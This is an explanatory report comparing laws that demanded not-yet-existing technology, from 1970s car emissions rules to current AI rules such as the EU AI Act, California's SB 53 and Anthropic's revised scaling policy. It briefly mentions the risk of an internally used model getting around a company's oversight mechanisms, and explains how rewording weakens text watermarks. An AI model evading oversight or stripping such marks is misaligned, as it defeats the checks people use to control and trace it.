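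Possible applicants also told PUBLIC that they would take part only if accreditation brought commercial benefits, such as credibility or an advantage in winning contracts. Suppliers of server-side tools can expect some of these benefits without a Technology Notice, because many platforms already buy such tools. But suppliers of scanners for encrypted messengers have hardly any willing customers among the largest companies, so they depend on Ofcom to create demand. If Ofcom seems unlikely to use the power, investors have little reason to fund development. The promise to wait for feasibility may therefore discourage these suppliers more than it discourages the messaging companies, which never intended to build a scanner.

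They may also have to wait to find out. PUBLIC expected the accreditation scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up, and each accreditation to take another 4 to 9 months. If Ofcom started when the government published the standards in September 2026, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028. It could happen sooner, because Ofcom has dropped the independent performance tests, which were the most complex part of the scheme PUBLIC studied.

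Even a well-funded supplier could show on its own only that its software recognises abuse images and runs on an ordinary phone. To show that the software works inside WhatsApp without creating new security holes, it would need access to WhatsApp's code and help from WhatsApp's engineers. Ofcom could try to obtain that help through a skilled person's report or a development notice, but the people who knew the app best would still work for a company that wanted scanning to be found infeasible.

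## What happened when other laws demanded technology that did not exist?

Laws that demanded technology that did not yet exist have had mixed results. American carmakers eventually made the 90% cut in emissions that Congress had ordered, five or six years late, and plastics makers met a limit they had called unattainable. But when a law called for 500 million gallons of a new fuel in 2012, almost none was produced. A 2021 order to fit cars with drunk-driver detection had not led to even a proposed rule by February 2026.

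Such laws also face an objection of principle. Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, imagined in *The Morality of Law* (1964) a king who failed to make law in eight ways. One was to command things that his subjects couldn't do. Fuller thought that officials who inherit such a rule must either punish people for failing to do the impossible, which is unjust, or overlook the breach, which weakens respect for the law. He also considered the defence that a demanding rule pushes people to do more, as a good teacher does by asking for more than pupils can manage. Fuller replied that the teacher can still congratulate a pupil who falls short, but an official has to decide whether someone broke the law.

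The usual answer is that what is impossible today may become possible later. Fuller's king had a rule that gave people ten seconds to appear before the throne, and no amount of research would have helped them comply. A law passed in 1970 that set requirements for 1975 cars left time to invent the technology. Fuller's objection applies only if the technology still doesn't exist when the deadline arrives, so much depends on what the law provides for in that case.

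### The 90% cut in car emissions

California's 1960 exhaust law applied only once working devices existed, but Congress set a deadline before they did. The Clean Air Act amendments of 31 December 1970 limited cars of the 1975 model year to a tenth of the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide allowed for 1970 models, and required them to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The amendments also required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later.

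The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, on four conditions. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or to public health, and the carmaker had to have made "all good faith efforts" to comply. The carmaker also had to show that effective technology was not available in time, and the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated otherwise in its continuing study. A carmaker therefore had to prove that it couldn't comply, whereas a British messaging company has nothing to prove until Ofcom starts the procedure for a notice.

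Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester applied for suspensions in spring 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused them all, and the four American companies challenged his decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the court's ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles.

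The EPA had filled the gap by predicting a car's emissions at 50,000 miles, multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars it used a factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor, well under the limit of 0.41, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's, which would fail. General Motors had hardly tested the type of catalytic converter that the EPA preferred, so the EPA combined exhaust data from a General Motors car with performance data from converters tested mainly on Fords.

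The court agreed with the EPA that "available" could include improvements that engineers would probably make before 1975. But the companies had produced the only real test results, and the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable enough to outweigh them. It hadn't, so the court sent the decision back.

The judges also disagreed with the EPA about whether wrongly refusing a suspension would be worse than wrongly granting one. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency could correct a wrongful refusal later by relaxing the limits, but could probably not take back a suspension once companies had relied on it. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead, and cars with the new controls drove worse. If the EPA relaxed the limits at the last minute because General Motors wasn't ready, Ford would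 be left selling cleaner cars that stalled more often. When companies expect a deadline to move, each of them therefore has a reason not to be first.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus suspended the limits for a year and set interim ones. His decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), gives these figures in grams per mile:

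| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limit, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The original limits required emissions to be about 95% lower than those of cars with no controls. The interim limits required a cut of about 83% in most states and 90% in California. Ruckelshaus expected the Californian limits to force companies to fit catalytic converters to every car they sold in the state, about a tenth of the national market. He expected this to teach them to mass-produce converters for a smaller market before they had to do it nationwide.

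Converters appeared on 1975 models, but the full limits did not take effect a year later. The carmakers asked for more time, and hearings on one of their requests established that converters also produced sulphuric acid, according to the White House (1975). Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, record that Congress eventually delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit. They cite an EPA estimate that the 90% cut cost about $746 a car.

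The officials were in a position like the one Fuller described. In theory the EPA could have stopped the big three from selling cars, but the court wrote that it would "undoubtedly never" do so when about one American job in seven depended on the industry. Officials let the companies miss the deadline, but they used a public procedure that Congress had provided, with stricter limits in the meantime. This probably damaged respect for the law less than quietly ignoring the breach would have.

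### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from one of its plants had died of a very rare liver cancer. The industry then followed a limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) in the air, although Dow Chemical had recommended 50 ppm in 1961. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Within days, an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice at that level. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, which was about the lowest level that instruments could detect.

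Manufacturers said engineering would never get them to the required level. A consultant's report for the government partly agreed. For PVC plants, it found "infeasibility" or great uncertainty in getting below an average of 10 to 15 ppm. It estimated that reaching the lowest detectable level would raise the cost of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound.

OSHA accepted that companies could not reach 1 ppm for every job in the near future, but expected that they would eventually do so "for most job classifications most of the time". Companies had to use whatever engineering measures were feasible, and give workers respirators where those weren't enough. They could therefore comply from the start, though clumsily and expensively, and every improvement in the plant would reduce the need for respirators. Australia similarly requires a messaging company excused from scanning to take other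 action, though the alternatives there are much less effective substitutes.

The manufacturers sued and lost. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit held that a safety regulator may require the development of new technology, and the judges thought that the companies needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* observed that the court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. However, the judges did have some evidence that it could. Companies had made similarly pessimistic predictions about the 50 ppm limit, then made large improvements within weeks. Goodrich cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year.

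The limit took effect in spring 1975, and most plants appear to have met it by about 1976. NIOSH, the government's occupational health research institute, later described controls that worked in three of the main processes for making PVC. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared OSHA's forecasts with what happened. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), a campaign against exaggerated claims about the cost of regulation, summarises the report as showing that compliance cost far less than opponents had predicted.

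But vinyl chloride is a weaker precedent for demanding an invention than it first seems. Some of the worst exposure came from workers climbing into the reactors to chip plastic off the walls, while other companies were already cleaning theirs with machines or high-pressure water. The companies were wrong about what they could achieve, but much of the progress came from using known methods and fixing leaks, which required no scientific discovery.

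### Cellulosic biofuel

In 2007 Congress set yearly quotas for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from woody or fibrous material such as straw and wood chips, although almost nobody was producing it commercially. The quotas were to rise from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022. The duty to buy the fuel fell mainly on oil refiners.

Each year the law required the EPA to predict how much cellulosic fuel companies would make, and to lower the quota to match if the prediction was below it. Accurate predictions would have ensured that refiners never had to buy more fuel than existed, but the EPA's predictions were much too high. It predicted 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6 million for 2011, and no qualifying fuel appeared in either year. For 2012 it predicted 8.65 million gallons, equivalent to 10.45 million gallons of ethanol, against a quota of 500 million (D.C. Circuit, 2013).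 Actual production was about 20,000 gallons. Refiners had to buy credits from the government to make up for the fuel that wasn't available.

The refiners' trade association challenged the 2012 figure. The EPA had deliberately erred on the high side because a larger quota would encourage investment in the fuel. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit struck down the prediction because it "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". Judge Williams accepted that Congress wanted to promote the technology, but not that Congress wanted this aim to influence the EPA's prediction.

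Williams also distinguished this case from the one about cars. A regulator may base a requirement on future technology, but the EPA was pressuring the refiners, while other companies had the expertise and stood to profit from the invention. He compared this to telling the fuel's producers to do a good job and threatening to fine their customers if they didn't.

The EPA later agreed to reconsider its 2013 figure as well, and reduced it to about 810,000 gallons, compared with a quota of 1 billion. Volumes rose after the EPA decided in 2014 that gas from landfills could count. But the EPA still required only 630 million gallons in 2022, about 4% of the original quota for that year, and expected landfill and similar gas to supply nearly all of it.

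The escape clause spared refiners from paying for anything close to the full quotas, but it also meant that the quotas gave investors little assurance. A company thinking of building a plant knew that if it and its competitors fell short, the EPA would cut the quota to whatever they had produced.

### Detecting drunk drivers

In November 2021 Congress told the US transport secretary to require new cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The technology must be accurate and "passive", so it can't rely on the driver blowing into a tube. The secretary had three years to issue the rule, and carmakers would then have two or three more to comply.

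The duty therefore falls first on the government. The rule must also satisfy an older law, which requires car safety standards to be practicable and objective. If the secretary finds that no rule can meet these requirements yet, the secretary can take up to three more years, until November 2027. Until there is a rule, the secretary must report to Congress at least once a year on why there is none, what carmakers can do and when to expect one.

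The deadline of November 2024 passed without a rule. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, gives no date for one. It came fourteen months after the previous report, so the agency was also late in meeting its duty to explain the delay. In January the House of Representatives had rejected an attempt to block funding for the mandate, the Dallas Express reported.

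NHTSA found no commercially available product that detects alcohol both passively and accurately. Its main worry is errors. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA calculates that a system with 99.9% accuracy could still make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes. If the error rate applied to every trip, there would be about 227 million. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. If we apply the formula for message scanners to these figures, a system that was right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones, so only 36% of its interventions would be correct. But crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in 2023, so many people might think many needless delays worthwhile.

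NHTSA also needs to develop tests that let a manufacturer know for certain whether a car will pass. To develop them, it wants to study how sensors behave inside real vehicles, but no carmaker sells a car with a suitable alcohol sensor, and carmakers have little reason to fit one before there is a rule. A public-private programme has been working on sensors since 2008.

The reports at least give Congress and the public the reasons there is no rule, as Ofcom's annual reports do in Britain. But nobody faces a penalty for another year of delay. Congress wrote the arrangement as a deadline, but it is closer to a deferral clause than to the Clean Air Act.

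### California's nuclear ban

In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the state's energy commission found that a "demonstrated technology or means" existed for disposing of high-level nuclear waste, and that the responsible federal agency had approved it. The ban exempted plants already under construction. The legislature passed it shortly before a vote on a stricter ballot measure, which Californians rejected by about two to one. The ban is a clear example of a law that prohibits an activity until a safeguard is ready, without setting a deadline or requiring anyone to develop the safeguard.

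The commission concluded in 1978 that the condition had not been met, and no company has built a new nuclear plant in the state under the law. Two power companies challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban because California had an economic reason for it. Without a way to dispose of spent fuel, plants might run out of storage space and have to shut down, leaving the state short of electricity.

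The federal government promised to start taking the waste by January 1998 and still hasn't opened a permanent site. It chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but abandoned the plan in 2010 after Nevada fiercely opposed it. Finland has built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, but California requires federal approval, which a foreign repository does not by itself provide.

In the earlier incentive model, a prohibition gives a company a strong reason to develop the safeguard. That reasoning fails here because the power companies couldn't remove the obstacle. They could have paid for research, but they had no authority to choose or approve a national disposal site. For much of the time, the main obstacle was also political rather than technical.

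Whether the ban succeeded depends on what its supporters wanted. It did not noticeably speed up waste disposal, but it stopped companies from building new plants that would produce waste before there was somewhere to put it. The ban may also have prevented the generation of a good deal of low-carbon electricity. The amount is hard to estimate, because American power companies stopped ordering new reactors almost everywhere in the late 1970s, including in states with no ban.

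### What separates success from failure

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) offers one of the best comparisons, between the Clean Air Act and a 1969 federal mandate for airbags. Both required the same American carmakers to fit technology that wasn't ready. Catalytic converters were on the road by 1975, while airbags did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years. Gerard and Lave found that the airbag was not especially complex or expensive by comparison, and they attribute the difference to politics and to how regulators carried out the two policies.

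A measurable target helps, because everyone can tell whether a company has met it. The Clean Air Act set limits in grams per mile, and OSHA set them in parts per million. The drunk-driving law requires technology that works "accurately", and more than four years later NHTSA had not decided how accurate it must be. Ofcom's draft accreditation standards leave a similar gap because they set no maximum false positive rate. But a measurable target is not enough, since the biofuel quotas were measurable too.

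Companies must also believe that they will be penalised if they fail. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation* (Hart, 2018) lists a credible threat of enforcement among twelve conditions that make innovation more likely. The Clean Air Act's ultimate penalty was too drastic to be believable, yet General Motors and Ford invested heavily anyway. Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law, according to work by Gerard and Lave described in a book that Hudson quotes in *Regulator credibility*. The milder threat in Ruckelshaus's decision, of losing sales in California, was probably more credible.

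Patent counts suggest that companies invent less when the pressure stops. Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 successful patent applications by companies for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. The annual number rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below fifty until the late 1980s, when California and then Congress began to tighten the limits again. Patents are a rough measure of invention, and companies might have filed fewer because they had solved the main problem. Still, the pattern fits Hart's finding that companies innovate more when they expect rules to keep getting stricter.

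Rival suppliers did much of the inventing. Ten of the fifteen companies with the most patents in the study by Lee and colleagues were suppliers rather than carmakers. Suppliers were also a source of information that the carmakers might not have given the regulator. In 1972 the EPA used its legal powers to obtain results from makers of catalysts and other devices, who had run 116 of the 500 test cars. These results were especially useful because the 1969 antitrust settlement, which made it harder for the carmakers to delay together, had also stopped them from sharing their research, making it harder for anyone to know what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the settlement as creating an "information vacuum".

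The five cases differ most clearly in whether the party under the duty could do anything about the missing technology. Carmakers could redesign their cars, and PVC manufacturers could change their plants. But refiners could not lower the cost of turning straw into fuel without entering another industry, and power companies could not open a federal waste site. A duty on a company that can only wait is closer to a tax than to technology-forcing. By this test, Britain's power applies to the right kind of company, because WhatsApp controls its own app. But that control also makes obstruction easier, and scanning could undermine the privacy the app is meant to provide, whereas a cleaner car still served its purpose.

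The technology also has to be close enough that companies can see promising ways to comply, which Hart calls a "target-rich" landscape. Power companies predicted bankruptcy when the EPA required them to remove sulphur from their smoke, but the equipment turned out to be inexpensive, partly because the EPA had helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing designs. Hart's example of overreach is California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars, which regulators had to scale back when carmakers couldn't build them at a reasonable price. Companies now sell millions of electric cars a year, so the law might look more like a success that came too early, though it is hard to say how much it contributed to those sales.

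### The trouble with famous cases

These five cases can't show how often technology-forcing works. An article published by Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 "probably the most famous" law of this kind in American history, and it is presumably famous partly because it worked. The Cry Wolf Project looks for industry predictions that proved too gloomy, but nobody seems to collect the cases in which companies correctly said that something was impossible. Some of those laws will have been quietly amended in ways that few scholars thought worth studying, and others will never have passed because legislators believed the companies.

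Legislators also don't pick technologies at random. Catalytic converters had passed California's tests in 1964, six years before Congress set its deadline. If Congress tends to demand technology that engineers have nearly worked out, its successes are weak evidence of how demands for more distant technology would turn out.

Hart says that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees innovation. With twelve conditions to choose from, it is also easy to explain any result afterwards. The comparison between converters and airbags is better evidence than most, because the industry, the country and the period were the same, but it covers only two cases.

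## Which AI laws and commitments already ask for more than developers can deliver?

Few AI laws now in force require something developers plainly can't deliver. The European Union makes them mark AI-generated content, but the marks have to work only as far as is technically feasible. Its requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively is harder to meet, and legislators have postponed it until at least December 2027. American states mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The most demanding rules, which would stop a company from building or releasing a system until it was safe, exist mainly as proposals and companies' own promises. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made the best-known of these promises and gave up much of it in February 2026.

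### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply systems for generating audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The next sentence requires their methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", and lets them take account of cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content.

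The feasibility qualification applies only to how well the marks work. A company may have complied even if its marks are easy to remove, but it has broken the law if it adds none, unless an exception covers it, such as the one for ordinary editing tools.

The type of content matters because a watermark in text is harder to detect when the text is short or has been reworded. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a mark that readers can't see. Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and nudges the model towards the green ones. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time, so about half the words in human writing are green by chance, and the nudge raises the share to 70% in the model's writing. A 200-word answer would have about 140 green words, and fewer than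 one in a hundred million human passages of that length would have that many. But a 16-word caption would have only about 11, and about one human caption in ten would have at least as many. If someone reworded half of the 200-word answer, its count would fall to about 120. A checker that flagged every 200-word passage with at least 120 green words would wrongly flag about 3,000 of every million human passages of that length.

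In June the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies comply. Independent experts drew it up, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). In their first draft, in December 2025, the experts accepted that no single technique yet met all the requirements and asked companies to combine several. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance. But following it gives a company no legal presumption of compliance, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. Each company therefore has to decide for itself how good a mark is feasible, and a regulator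 may later disagree.

The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The regulation gave companies four more months for systems already on the market, although the Commission had proposed six. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, that period ended on 2 December.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", but it makes no exception for a system that nobody can effectively oversee. On a strict reading, a company couldn't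 sell such a system for a high-risk use.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people often can't do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the software, and when they overrule it they often make the result worse. The policies can do harm because an agency can justify using a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt a system.

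Article 14 partly addresses this criticism. It requires designers to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not itself require a test of whether the overseers catch the system's mistakes. A company could supply a clear screen, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and a regulator might struggle to prove that the oversight was ineffective.

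The article's most precise requirement covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. A regulator can easily check whether a company's system enforces this, but two people can still make the same mistake.

### Fixed dates instead of a readiness test

Article 14 and the other high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices. But the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed in order to know how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until six months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Even without that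 confirmation, the duties would apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Council and the European Parliament both rejected the link to standards and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation they adopted in July 2026 made the Commission's long-stop dates the starting dates. According to the regulation, the duties would have been much more expensive to meet in August 2026 because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The regulation also directs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in good time, to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays.

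The final version is more lenient than the proposal in one respect, because the duties can't start early if the standards arrive early. But it removes an incentive for delay. Companies' own engineers help to write European standards, so under the Commission's version a company that disliked the duties would have had a reason to let the work run late. Under the final version, a late standard leaves the company with a duty and less guidance on how to meet it. However, legislators have now moved the dates once, and companies may reasonably expect them to do so again. In the earlier model of incentives, that expectation makes a fixed date work more like a deferral clause.

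Under the regulation, a company that has put one unit of a system on the market before the duties apply can generally keep selling that type of system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027, although the exemption may not last long because AI products change so often.

The Commission proposed waiting for documents and institutions, whereas the British ministers' assurance was about waiting for a technology. The difference matters for Article 14 because a standards body can define effective oversight but can't make it possible. If nobody can effectively oversee a complex system by 2027, the standards body would have to write a test that no product could pass or accept something less than effective oversight.

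### Duties that lawmakers softened

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. One required generated content to be "true and accurate", which, read literally, would have banned fiction as well as errors. No developer could guarantee compliance, because language models sometimes produce falsehoods as fluently as facts.

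The final measures, which have applied since 15 August 2023, require providers to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service. The draft would also have required providers to ensure that their training data was truthful and, if a model produced prohibited content, to retrain it within three months so that it didn't do so again. The final text calls for effective measures to improve the data. It still mentions retraining, but without the three-month limit.

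The regulator did not relax its political rules in the same way. For example, both versions flatly prohibit content that incites the subversion of state power. Developers cannot guarantee that a model will never produce such text, any more than they can guarantee that it will always be accurate. In 2024, the standards committee TC260 published a technical document that made the duty more manageable. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

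A model can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, although the measures may still prohibit every one of them. This is close to the situation Fuller warned about. The authorities can tolerate failures by a company they trust and punish another company for the same failures. The measurable test does help honest developers, because they know before they launch what they have to achieve.

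The EU has softened a smaller duty that was already in force. From February 2025, the AI Act required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Since July 2026, companies have only had to support its development, and the EU regulation includes a statement that this "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level".

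### Plans, reports and audits in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company handles the risk of a model it uses internally getting around the company's oversight mechanisms. The company must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

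The law does not say how much risk is too much, or require any particular safeguard to work. A developer can always comply by promising only what it can do. It can also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But an ambitious promise becomes a legal liability, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. Similarly, California's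 earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

Illinois's SB 315 requires more than either of these laws. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, but large developers don't have to get annual independent audits until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other state had required such audits.

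This lead time gives auditors a chance to develop methods that hardly exist yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but it says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews and calls its own an experiment. How difficult the audits are will depend on what auditors have to confirm. They can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Confirming that the tests show what a model would do outside the laboratory is a much harder scientific problem, and an extra year may not be enough to solve it.

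Illinois did not require a finding that auditors are ready before audits begin. If they aren't ready by 2028, companies will presumably buy whatever audits are available. The danger is that a shallow audit could look thorough, much as a person with a stop button can look like effective oversight.

### Bans until a system is safe

Since 2 December 2026, a narrow EU ban has barred companies from selling certain AI systems in the EU until the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban covers systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

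A company's safeguards therefore don't have to be perfect, but it can't rely only on matching other companies, because even the best available safeguards might not reduce the risk sufficiently. The authorities will have to decide what "sufficiently" means. Developers can already remove harmful pictures from the training data and filter requests and results, among other methods, so the ban probably demands better use of existing tools more than a new invention.

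A much broader proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

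This resembles California's ban on new nuclear plants, but California named the body that would decide whether its condition had been met, while the statement leaves open who would measure scientific consensus. Scientists would also have to agree about the safety of a machine that nobody could lawfully build. They could study weaker systems and develop theory, but it is unclear how far the results would apply to the more powerful machine. Supporters can reply that this uncertainty is why a ban is needed, and that those who want to build the machine should have to show that it is safe. A ban would also give companies a strong reason to work on control, though, as with California's nuclear waste, they could satisfy only part of the condition, because laboratory work can't produce public support.

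In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. His essay of 30 November proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of development. One proposal would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

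That would be a prohibition until ready, with a new condition at each level of capability. It would require less than the superintelligence statement does, because a company would have to deal only with the dangers of its next model. Its effect would depend on how the law defined a "corresponding" improvement. A list of safeguards written in advance might be out of date by the time a model reached the threshold, but if legislators left the decision to a regulator, companies couldn't know beforehand what they had to build.

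On the same day, Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. "Always" makes no exception for cases where control isn't feasible. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). But the compact is only a proposal for an international agreement, and Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Governments can easily commit to permanent human control if they haven't yet decided what a company must do when it can't guarantee that control.

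### Companies' promises to hold back

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a promise of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could fine a company that broke its promise.

Anthropic already had a more detailed version in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels and set out the safeguards each level would need. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer.

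Anthropic revised the conditions as they came closer to applying. In October 2024 it replaced some specific tests and controls with broader aims, partly because the science of testing was not mature enough to support precise safety margins. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard to no longer require protecting models against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the dangers at that level did not call for this protection. The explanation may well have been right, but outsiders had only eight days to examine it before the company applied the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

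Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, on 24 February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The old version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

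Anthropic argues that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but any company near the lead could make it, and if all of them did, none would pause. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

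### What remains of Anthropic's promise

The current policy still promises delay in two situations, and both depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Promise |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
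| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| At least one competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's argument for the change is about the last situation. The other two require good evidence about competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards, so even the weaker promise depends partly on AI verification. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" and will have to use its judgment.

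The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, so their models advance as if they had nine times the computing power. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, as if they had 81 times (9 × 9) the computing power.

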